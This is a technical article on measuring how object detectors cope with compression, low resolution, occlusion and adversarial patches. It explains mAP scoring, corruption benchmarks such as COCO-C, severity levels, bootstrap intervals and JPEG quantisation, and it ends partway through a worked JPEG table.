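# Robustness of object detectors to compression, low resolution, partial occlusion and adversarial patches

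## How an object detector works and how its accuracy is scored

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a rectangular box, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Image classification is a simpler task, in which the model gives the whole image one label without locating any objects. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras all use detectors, often on small processors that must process each frame in a few milliseconds.

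Developers usually publish a detector's accuracy on a standard collection of good photographs, but cameras in service often deliver worse pictures. A video encoder may have removed detail, the object may be so distant that it covers only a few pixels, or something may be partly blocking it (partial occlusion). Someone may also have placed an adversarial patch in view, which is a printed or displayed pattern optimised to make a detector miss, mislabel or invent an object. To measure how much any of these reduces accuracy, a tester has to know how a picture reaches the detector and how researchers score the boxes it outputs.

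### From the scene to the detector

A lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor, which converts it into a grid of numbers. The camera's image signal processor reconstructs the colours, suppresses noise and sharpens edges. A codec, such as JPEG for still pictures or H.264 for video, then compresses the result for storage or transmission. Before detection, software decodes the picture and resizes it to the dimensions the detector accepts.

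Occlusion and adversarial patches are present in the scene itself, so every later step also alters a patch. The lens blurs it, the codec simplifies it and resizing shrinks it. Compression damage arises in the codec. Low resolution arises in two places, first in the camera image, where distance, focal length and sensor determine how many pixels the object covers, and then in resizing, which removes some of those pixels.

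The resizing step is easy to forget because it is usually automatic. Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, point out that a detector's input layer has a constant size and that most YOLO models automatically resize images by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its old neighbours. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide is resized for an input 640 pixels wide, a pedestrian 60 pixels tall in the original frame is only 20 pixels tall in the model's input. "Pixels on target", the height or width of an object in pixels, can refer to either number, so a test result has to state which.

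The order in which images are degraded and resized matters for the same reason. Niżeniec and colleagues added noise, blur and brightness changes at the original resolution, before resizing, because real degradation normally happens at that stage. A blur 6 pixels wide in the 1,920-pixel frame is only 2 pixels wide after the reduction. Applying a 6-pixel blur to the smaller image would be a much harsher test, even though both tests could be described as using a 6-pixel blur.

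### Three families of detector

Nearly all current detectors start with a backbone, a neural network that turns the image into feature maps. These are coarse grids in which each cell summarises one region of the image. The stride is the spacing between cells in image pixels. Detector families differ in how they turn these grids into bounding boxes.

A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. R-CNN was the first of this family, and Faster R-CNN made the approach practical by building the proposal step into the network. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that this design achieves strong accuracy but needs considerable computation. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object, are still the familiar examples. They matter here mostly because many older robustness tests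 used them. Nearly all the newest fast detectors belong to the other two families.

One-stage detectors, such as SSD, RetinaNet and the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series, skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes at every grid position in a single pass. Ultralytics released a recent example, YOLO26, in January 2026 in five sizes. One of its two output heads produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image, one for each cell in three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 laid over a 640-pixel input. During training, a common rule assigns an object to the grid positions whose centres fall inside its box. If the object is smaller than the finest stride, typically 8 pixels, its box may contain no centre, and the object then contributes nothing to training. To address this, Jocher and colleagues temporarily enlarge tiny boxes when choosing the grid positions, but keep the true box as the target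 the network must predict.

Transformer detectors descend from DETR, the "detection transformer" of 2020. They use attention, a mechanism that computes each position's features from a weighted mixture of other positions, including distant parts of the image. Each of a fixed number of queries, often 300, produces one candidate object. In training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query, which discourages duplicate detections. Early versions were too slow for live video, but RT-DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR have mostly solved that problem. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) report in *RF-DETR* that their largest model was, to their knowledge, the first real-time detector to pass 60 on the benchmark score explained below. The families of detectors have also become less distinct. Removing RF-DETR's decoder in effect turns it into a one-stage detector, and YOLO26 has adopted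 one-to-one matching.

### Confidence scores and duplicate boxes

A detector's raw output contains far more boxes than there are objects, so the operator sets a confidence threshold and the system discards every box that scores below it. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) warned that most deep-learning detectors are poorly calibrated, meaning that their scores do not match the share of correct detections. Of the boxes scored 0.8, for example, more or fewer than 80% may be correct. A threshold that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

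Many of the surplus boxes are near-copies around the same object. Removing them requires a measure of overlap, and the standard one is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by the two boxes ÷ area covered by the two boxes together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses IoU to remove overlapping boxes from the list. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all remaining boxes of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the next remaining box. Its running time varies in dense scenes, and in a crowd it can delete a box that belongs to a different object nearby.

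Transformer detectors don't need NMS, and since YOLOv10 in 2024 some one-stage models don't either. YOLO26 has a default head that returns at most 300 boxes without NMS, and a dense head that uses NMS and is usually slightly more accurate. According to Jocher and colleagues, some deployment software lacks an operation that the default head needs, in which case the export tool automatically switches to the dense head. Two products can therefore run the same YOLO26 model with different final steps, so a test record should include which head was used.

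### Counting right and wrong answers

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew. The common procedure is that of COCO, the benchmark described below, whose official scoring code Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, hosts in a near-verbatim copy. The code takes the detections of one class in order of confidence. Each detection claims the unclaimed real object with which it overlaps most, provided that their IoU reaches a set level, for instance 0.5. A detection that claims an object is a true positive (TP). One that claims nothing is a false positive (FP), and this includes a second box on an object that another detection has already claimed. Real objects left over at the end are false negatives (FN). Three ratios follow:

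- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of returned boxes that are right.
- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

Suppose an image contains three real objects and the detector returns five boxes. The table shows the running totals as the confidence threshold drops to admit one more box at a time.

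| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.60 | no | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.40 | yes | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the precision and recall columns into one number. In the form that *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives, it adds up the precision at each rank, weighted by the increase in recall at that rank:

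AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Recall rises only at ranks 1, 3 and 5, by one third each time, so average precision is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60) ÷ 3, or about 0.756. COCO's code instead replaces each precision value with the highest value found at the same or any greater recall, then averages the precision at 101 evenly spaced recall levels. That also gives about 0.756 here, though the two methods can give different results when a class has few examples.

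Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. The COCO convention also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so tighter boxes score higher. Papers often report mAP on a scale of 0 to 100 and call it just "AP". A subscript marks a single IoU threshold, so AP50 is the score when a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

### COCO and its size classes

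Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO* (Common Objects in Context), collected 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and had crowd workers outline 2.5 million objects in 91 categories. They searched for pairs of things, such as "dog + car", to avoid tidy portraits of one object. The images average 7.7 labelled objects each, compared with 2.3 in the earlier PASCAL VOC dataset. Detector papers today normally report results on 5,000 validation images and 80 categories. Small and half-hidden objects are already common in these images, so a "clean" COCO score means only that the tester has added no further damage.

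COCO sorts objects by their area in the original image. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, medium objects cover 1,024 to 96 × 96 = 9,216 pixels, and large objects cover more than that. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with three recent ones. The table shows the largest version of each detector. The accuracy figures for the other three come from their developers' publications.

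| Detector | AP (0.50–0.95) | AP50 | AP, small objects | AP, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-X | 56.9 | 74.1 | 41.3 | 72.7 |
| ECDet-X | 57.9 | 76.0 | 38.7 | 76.1 |
| RF-DETR-X | 58.6 | 77.4 | 40.3 | 76.2 |
| GTR-X | 59.4 | 77.3 | 42.1 | 76.4 |

The four models lie within 2.5 points of each other overall, and each of them loses more than 30 points between large and small objects. Some of that gap comes from the arithmetic of IoU. If a predicted box sits 4 pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 0.92 for an object 100 pixels square and 0.67 for one 20 pixels square. The same error passes nine of COCO's ten IoU levels in the first case and four in the second. (Jocher and colleagues give YOLO26 a top score of 57.5 where the table has 56.9; the two output heads are the likely explanation.)

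### What mAP leaves out

AP became the standard because precision and recall change with the confidence threshold, and a comparison at one arbitrary threshold could favour either model. A deployed system, however, runs at one threshold. If fog or compression halved every score in the five-box example above, AP would stay at 0.756, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But a system with its threshold at 0.5, which found two of the three objects before, would now find none.

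AP can also overstate the effect of a degradation. If the degradation erases only the fifth box, AP falls to 0.556, but the system with the 0.5 threshold behaves exactly as before because it was already discarding that box.

Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) made the same criticism in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, using three hypothetical detectors. The first finds half the objects and makes no mistakes. The second finds all of them but puts a near-duplicate box beside each one, and the third falls in between. All three have an AP of 0.5. In tests of Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD on COCO, the best confidence threshold varied considerably between classes and between models. *GRAIN* (2026) still reports COCO-style AP, with the usual limit of 100 boxes per image unless a dataset officially allows 500.

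A robustness test should therefore report precision and recall at the working threshold alongside mAP. Equal thresholds are a poor basis for comparing two detectors because models assign scores so differently. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a paper on patch defences, instead compared detectors at equal recall on clean images, which is also a sensible rule for tests of compression, low resolution and partial occlusion.

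The clean baseline needs the same care, because preparing a model for deployment can lower its accuracy even when the images are unchanged. Robinson and colleagues converted published models to TensorRT, NVIDIA's deployment format, and ran the YOLO models at a threshold of 0.01, far below what most working systems would use. The medium YOLOv8 fell from its published 50.2 AP to 49.3, and to 47.3 when the software stored numbers at half precision. D-FINE fell from 55.1 to 0.5 at half precision, but scored 55.0 after the team changed an export setting. If a tester measures clean accuracy on the research version and degraded accuracy on the product, such losses will be mistaken for effects of compression or blur.

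### Average damage and the worst case

For accidental degradation, it makes sense to sample typical conditions and report an average, because bad weather and low-quality codecs are not chosen to cause the most detection errors. Niżeniec and colleagues define robustness as the difference between mAP on undistorted images and mAP on distorted ones, averaged over all the distortions in the test. Corruption benchmarks take the same approach on a larger scale. The result for each distortion should be reported alongside the average, because a detector that loses 2 points under each of nine distortions and 40 points under a tenth has a mean loss of only 5.8.

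A good average score offers little protection against an adversary, who searches for the most harmful change within reach. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) cut the mAP of an original DETR model on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97 with optimised changes of at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, too faint for a person to notice. They altered the image file directly, which someone holding a printed patch in front of a camera cannot do.

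An average over typical conditions remains valid as long as those conditions stay typical, but a worst-case result can also become outdated when someone finds a stronger attack, because a failed attack proves only that this particular attack failed. In Jayasundara and colleagues' comparison, the strongest earlier attack reduced the mAP of DINO, a later transformer detector, from 56.8 to 7.3, and their own attack reduced it to 1.44.

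## Designing a degradation test

A degradation test runs a detector on images with known damage and compares the results with those on undamaged images. The work normally goes in this order:

1. State the requirement as a number.
2. List the conditions that the camera will meet in use.
3. Decide for each condition whether to record real images or simulate the damage.
4. Choose severities, with closer steps near the point where the detector is likely to fail.
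5. Fix the measure, the confidence threshold and the reference for scoring.
6. Run the detector on the same images clean and degraded.
7. Plot the measure against severity for each condition, with a confidence interval at every point.

Suppose a roadside camera has to warn drivers of pedestrians. A usable requirement would be that, at the confidence threshold used in deployment, the detector finds at least 90% of pedestrians taller than 40 pixels in the camera image, with no more than one false box per 100 frames. A requirement such as "robust to bad weather" can't be tested because it doesn't specify anything to measure.

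*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful checklist of conditions to test. It sorts each degradation by its visible effect and by the stage where it arises: the environment, the lens and sensor, the image processing and codec, or data transfer. Damage that looks alike can have different causes. Defocus depends on the lens and the distance, motion blur depends on speed and exposure time, and smoothing by an image signal processor is often uniform across the picture. A detector that passes a test with simulated Gaussian blur may still fail on motion blur.

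The choice of measure can decide the result. In *Detection is solved, delineation is not* (2026), a study of tooth outlines on dental X-rays, changing the input resolution left mAP at an IoU of 0.5 unchanged to three decimal places but raised mAP over the stricter COCO range by 0.061. The confidence threshold also needs to be chosen carefully. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding rip currents in video, sets it on separate validation data by the same rule for every model, because choosing a threshold adds random variation, and choosing the one that scores best on the test images overstates performance.

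### The 2019 corruption benchmark

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built a test that many later ones adapt. They took 15 artificial corruptions from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, and made them work on images of any size. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage, which includes JPEG compression and pixelation. Each has five severity levels. Applying them to the test images of PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, produced Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. Every COCO validation image has 75 damaged versions, and a full run on COCO-C covers 375,000 images. Developers may not train on the 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a detector performs on damage absent from its training data. They can use four other corruptions during development.

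The benchmark has two summary measures. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the accuracy P over all C corruptions and S severity levels, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides that mean by the clean accuracy:

mPC = Σ P(c, s) ÷ (C × S)

rPC = mPC ÷ P(clean)

A detector with a clean mAP of 40 might score 30, 20 and 10 at three levels of blur, and 36, 34 and 32 at three levels of fog. The six scores average 27, so mPC is 27 and rPC is 27 ÷ 40, or 67.5%. Under the heaviest blur, however, the detector keeps only a quarter of its clean mAP.

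The table gives some of the published results. Pascal-C uses AP50 and the other two datasets use COCO-style AP.

| Detector | Dataset | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Pascal-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | COCO-C | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | COCO-C | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
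| Hybrid Task Cascade | COCO-C | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Cityscapes-C | 37.5 | 11.7 | 31.1% |

Michaelis and colleagues reported that corrupted images reduced detectors to 30–60% of their clean performance. The drop was largest on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects. The range describes detectors from 2019 and is not a reliable estimate for current ones.

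Relative performance (rPC) can mislead when clean scores differ, so a result needs the clean and corrupted scores as well. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone of Faster R-CNN with the largest ResNeXt raised its rPC on COCO-C from 50.2% to 56.6%, but both versions lost about 18 points to corruption. The ratio improved only because the ResNeXt version had a higher clean score. In another experiment, repainting all the training images with the textures of random paintings raised rPC on COCO-C from 50.2% to 65.6%, even though the clean score fell from 36.3 to 21.5 and the corrupted score from 18.2 to 14.1.

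The version of COCO-C also needs checking, because several datasets share the name. Becker and colleagues list a 2023 version that gives each image a single corruption at a single severity, and a 2024 version that simulates faulty cameras. Scores from these versions are not comparable.

### Real images or simulated ones

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses new pictures of COCO's 80 categories, found on the internet, instead of damaging COCO's own photographs. The dataset has 6,782 images and 26,624 labelled boxes in six groups: weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Only the weather group, with 961 images, resembles conditions a working camera would meet. The other groups mostly test whether a detector can recognise, for example, a drawn bicycle.

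Detectors that do well on COCO also tend to do well on COCO-O. To separate robustness from this general trend, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 older detectors, found a slope of 0.45, and defined:

effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O, 0.4 points below the line. DETR scored higher on both, with 42.0 and 17.1, but was 1.8 points below the line, so it generalised less well than expected from its COCO score. Faster R-CNN with a newer backbone, PVTv2-B2, was more than 4 points above the line. Unlike rPC, this measure does not automatically rise with the clean score, but it depends on which detectors define the line. Models trained on very large image collections did best, though Mao and colleagues warn that those collections may have included similar pictures.

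Natural images like these make it hard to isolate the effect of one condition. A foggy street in COCO-O has no matching image without fog, so a lower score may come from the fog or from harder scenes. Simulation provides exact pairs and lets the tester choose the strength, but the result may not resemble real degradation.

The evidence on that is mixed. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather driving images and tested it in real bad weather. It kept 99.3% of its accuracy in rain, but many of the "rainy" pictures showed only a wet road, so this is weak evidence about heavy rain. It kept 84.9% in snow, and a version trained on daytime images kept 71.7% at night. More encouragingly, adding repainted copies to the normal training images improved accuracy in rain, in snow and at night, as well as on all three synthetic benchmarks. Mao and colleagues later found that a detector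 trained with such images scored 20.4 on COCO-O, compared with 16.4 for the standard one.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares simulated damage with ACDC, a set of real driving images from adverse conditions. The models were for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, so the results may not carry over to detectors. Across models, the correlation between average accuracy under all the synthetic corruptions and accuracy on ACDC was 0.759. For single conditions it varied widely:

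| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.680 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the differences between models, so a brightness test is close to useless for choosing a model for night work. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison at severity level 3, but its conclusion that researchers need not collect degraded images is too strong. A high correlation means that models that do well in simulated snow tend to do well in real snow. It doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose in real snow, and whether a model meets a requirement such as 90% recall depends on that loss.

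Physics-based simulation is meant to narrow the gap by modelling the camera. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the software company Kitware, includes optical simulations that use pyBSM, the "Python Based Sensor Model". *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes pyBSM as an implementation of an earlier model of image formation, the ERIM Image Based Sensor Model. A model of this type uses properties such as the lens aperture, focal length, pixel size and viewing distance to calculate how much contrast remains at each level of detail. It then blurs and resamples a sharp picture to match and adds sensor noise. A tester can therefore estimate how a detector would perform with the camera 800 metres away instead of 500, which is more useful than knowing how it performs at "blur level 3".

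Correct equations are only part of validation, however. On NRTK's *Validation and Trust* page, last updated on 26 February 2026, Kitware reports having verified that the code does the intended calculations, gives the same output from the same random seed and rejects invalid parameters. It lists operational realism, benchmarking on real-world data and independent validation as still in progress, and it planned to compare pyBSM's simulated viewing distances with real long-range video in March 2026. Kitware recommends the toolkit for early screening and for comparing models, but advises against using it as the only validation, for regulatory certification or for precise predictions of real performance.

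The page also names two technical causes of error. The default settings are for ordinary colour images in visible light, so infrared or radar sensors need other parameters. Effects that occur together in a real camera may also interact differently when software applies them one after another, which is a problem for chains of degradations in general. For the roadside camera, a sensible compromise would be to sweep the full range of severities in simulation, then record a few hundred real images in the conditions where the detector comes closest to failing the requirement. If accuracy drops much more on the real images than the simulation predicted, the limit should not be based on the simulated curve.

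### What a severity level means

Nearly every corruption benchmark uses severity levels from 1 to 5, but these levels have no common unit. Becker and colleagues measured this in May 2026 with 59 degradation functions: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 that imitate camera or system faults. They applied each function at five levels to all 5,000 COCO validation images and ran four detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR.

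For each level they compared the damaged images with the originals by three measures. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is based on the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the pixel values:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ RMSE)

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means less change. At 20 dB, the typical pixel is off by about 25 of 255 brightness steps. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from the original and degraded images. The table shows PSNR for four of the functions, one of them in two versions.

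| Degradation (source of the function) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur (ImageNet-C style) | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur (image-quality research) | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Fog (ImageNet-C style) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Colour saturation (ImageNet-C style) | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
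| Faulty gamma correction (camera faults) | 14.5 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.5 |

The two blur functions have the same name, but level 3 of one does about as much damage as level 1 of the other. In the last row, level 1 changes the picture far more than level 2. An average over level 3 therefore mixes mild and severe damage, and "the detector tolerates level 3" is meaningless without the function and its settings.

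Some of Becker and colleagues' other values look wrong. For JPEG compression, they give a PSNR of 28.1 to 24.4 dB with the ImageNet-C function, but 4.9 to 0.5 dB with the function from image-quality research. At 4.9 dB, the typical pixel would be off by about 145 brightness steps, and ordinary JPEG compression does not cause errors that large. Pixelation in the same group stays at 8.5 dB at every level, although LPIPS rises from 0.196 to 0.547. Five functions, including impulse noise, stay at 50 dB at every level, which is the value for images that have not measurably changed. The SSIM values are also inconsistent. The two blurs both measure about 27.5 dB, but the loss of similarity is 0.003 in one table and 0.081 in the other.

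These oddities affect one of the paper's conclusions. Becker and colleagues found that ImageNet-C functions generally hurt YOLOv10 more than the image-quality functions at the same level, and attributed this to their different purposes. That may be right, but if five of the 24 image-quality functions left the pictures unchanged, they account for part of the difference. Anyone who reuses the software should first recompute PSNR on a few dozen images and look at the damaged pictures. The central point about severity numbers still holds, since the blur values are plausible in both versions.

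PSNR is a poor replacement for the level numbers because pixel error predicts detection loss poorly. Michaelis and colleagues plotted relative performance against RMSE for the corruptions in Pascal-C and found a weak correlation of 0.45, but in the unexpected direction: larger pixel changes went with better detection. Fog changes every pixel but leaves local shapes intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels and ruins detection. SSIM did slightly better, at 0.48. PSNR and SSIM are useful for describing a test and catching faulty code, but the horizontal axis of the curve should be something an engineer can control or observe, such as the encoder setting, the exposure time or the visibility in metres.

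Elastic distortion needs separate treatment because it moves objects while the labelled boxes stay where they were. A detector that correctly locates the moved object then gets a lower score.

### Human labels or the model's own clean output

Scoring a detector on degraded images requires a reference for the correct detections. The usual reference is a set of human labels drawn on the clean images, which remain valid as long as the degradation doesn't move anything. The alternative is to treat the detector's output on the clean images as correct and check when degradation changes it. This needs no annotators, so it works on any amount of footage.

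In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) simulated seven weather and lighting conditions on 60 dashcam frames and 40 COCO images, increasing each condition in steps of 2.5% of full strength. For each image, they recorded the lowest strength at which the predicted class changed or the box moved too far from its original position. Averaged over the images and conditions, this strength was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, 43.5% for YOLO11s, 43.0% for YOLOv5s and 39.6% for a model from the Detectron2 software library.

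Scoring a detector against human labels can give a different result from scoring it against its own output on clean images. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians in clear images and 60 in fog, of whom 56 were among the original 80 and 4 are new. Against human labels, its recall falls from 80% to 60%. Against its own clean output, it keeps 56 of 80, or 70%. The second method counts the 4 new correct detections as errors and ignores the 16 pedestrians the detector missed both times, because it measures consistency rather than correctness. When Pettersen and Zhu brightened the images, Faster R-CNN's output stayed the same on all 100 images even at full strength, while the other three models failed on average at 17% to 25% strength. Checking whether Faster R-CNN's unchanged output was correct would require labels.

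Stopping at the first failure can also make a detector look less robust than it is. In simulated snow, the confidence of all four models dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% strength and then recovered. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the simulation software because every model reacted at once. Such a drop can end the test of an image that the detector would have handled well at higher strengths. Pettersen and Zhu also suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above 70% fog because its average first failure was at 0.70. But the standard deviation was 0.18, so many images failed well before that point, which makes an average failure point too lenient as a safety limit.

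Human labels are the right reference for deciding whether a detector meets its requirement. Comparing the detector's output with its output on clean images suits unlabelled footage from cameras in service, where annotators can use a sudden change to find the frames worth labelling.

### Paired tests and confidence intervals

Testing a detector on clean and degraded versions of the same images removes a large source of random variation, because some scenes are harder than others whatever their quality. This only helps if the statistical analysis also keeps each clean image paired with its degraded version. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) warns that separate confidence intervals ignore the correlation between scores from the same images and can't show whether a difference is reliable.

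Suppose 1,000 images contain one pedestrian each. A detector finds 900 of the pedestrians when the images are clean and 870 when they are compressed. Compression makes it miss 40 that it had found and find 10 that it had missed. The 95% intervals for the two detection rates, calculated separately, are 88.1–91.9% and 84.9–89.1%. They overlap, so the loss might look like chance. Comparing the clean and compressed versions of each image gives a loss of 3.0 percentage points with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.4, which excludes zero.

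Recall has a simple formula for this, but mAP does not, because it ranks the detections from all images together. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the existing one:

1. Save every detection, its score and its overlaps for every image and condition.
2. From a set of N images, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
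3. For each image drawn, include its clean version and all its degraded versions.
4. Recalculate the complete result, such as clean mAP, degraded mAP and their ratio.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times or more and sort the results. The values at 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of the 95% interval.

*SPARC* (2026), a paper on matching images with text, follows this scheme with 5,000 draws and keeps all corrupted views of an image together. Repeated copies of an image need different identifiers, as *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* specifies, or the scoring code may merge them. The detector only needs to run once per image and condition, since the saved scores and overlaps are enough to recalculate mAP exactly, as *Detection is solved, delineation is not* points out.

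For video, the sampling unit should be the whole clip. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so treating them as independent makes the confidence interval far too narrow. *RipBench* uses its number of test videos, 71, as its effective sample size. Similarly, 10,000 roadside-camera frames from one foggy morning amount to little more than one observation of fog.

For a severity curve, *SNAP-UQ* (2025), a paper on uncertainty estimates for very small processors, resamples within each severity level and then averages over the corruption types, which gives a valid band around the curve. To judge whether level 4 is really worse than level 3, the tester should use the same resampled images at both levels. In the roadside example, the test shows that the detector meets the recall requirement at a given severity only if the lower end of the interval is at or above 90%.

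Intervals from the simple percentile method in step 5 may contain the true value less often than the nominal 95%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compares this method with the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which adjusts for skewed results. BCa intervals contained the true value more often in all 99 tests, which used the means of nine segmentation metrics and two classification metrics at nine sample sizes. The tests did not include detection mAP, but calculating both intervals would be prudent when the test set is small.

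Comparing the robustness of two detectors, A and B, requires one more subtraction:

(degraded A − degraded B) − (clean A − clean B)

Degradation has changed the gap between detectors A and B if the interval for that change excludes zero. A may still be ahead on both clean and degraded images, so a claim that the ranking reverses needs separate evidence that A is better on the clean images and B on the degraded ones.

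None of these intervals accounts for random variation in training or for how realistic the simulation is. *RipBench* estimates the effect of training separately, by retraining a model with three random seeds. A large test also produces false alarms. Testing 59 degradations at five levels gives 295 comparisons, and even if no degradation had any effect, about 15 of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. Before running the detector, the tester should therefore name the few comparisons that will decide whether it meets the requirement, and treat the others as tentative results to check in a further test.

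## Measuring the effect of JPEG and video compression

Compression is the easiest accidental degradation to simulate faithfully. A tester can run the camera's own encoder on good footage, at any setting, and reproduce the damage the camera would cause. The results are harder to interpret. Published studies agree that heavy compression ruins detection, but they disagree about mild compression, partly because of how codecs discard information.

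### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder processes a picture in five steps:

1. It converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Most encoders then halve the width and height of the colour channels, since people see colour less sharply than brightness.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value, so that the values lie around zero.
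3. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat surface to the finest checkerboard. Each weight is a coefficient.
4. It divides each coefficient by the matching entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers without further loss. Long runs of zeros take up almost no space.

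For pixel values f(x, y), the coefficient with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where the sum runs over all 64 pixels, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other frequency. The decoder multiplies each stored number by its table entry and reverses the transform, but it can't restore what the rounding removed. Any coefficient smaller than half its table entry comes back as zero.

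The user controls the table through a quality setting from 1 to 100. *First Gradually, Then Suddenly* (Gandor and Nalepa, 2022) notes that every divisor is 255 at quality 1 and 1 at quality 100, where rounding still loses a little information. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the quality setting isn't part of the JPEG standard. So two programs can use different tables for the same setting.

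A small example shows how fine detail disappears. Suppose a pale vertical pole, one pixel wide with a brightness of 130, runs through the fourth column of a block with a background brightness of 100. All eight rows are identical, so only the eight purely horizontal patterns have nonzero coefficients. The divisors below come from libjpeg, a widely used open-source encoder.

| Horizontal frequency | Coefficient | Divisor, quality 50 | Stored | Divisor, quality 15 | Stored |
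|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (block average) | −194.0 | 16 | −12 | 53 | −4 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 11 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| 2 | −39.2 | 10 | −4 | 33 | −1 |
| 3 | −23.6 | 16 | −1 | 53 | 0 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 24 | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 35.3 | 40 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| 6 | −16.2 | 51 | 0 | 170 | 0 |
| 7 (finest) | −41.6 | 61 | −1 | 203 | 0 |

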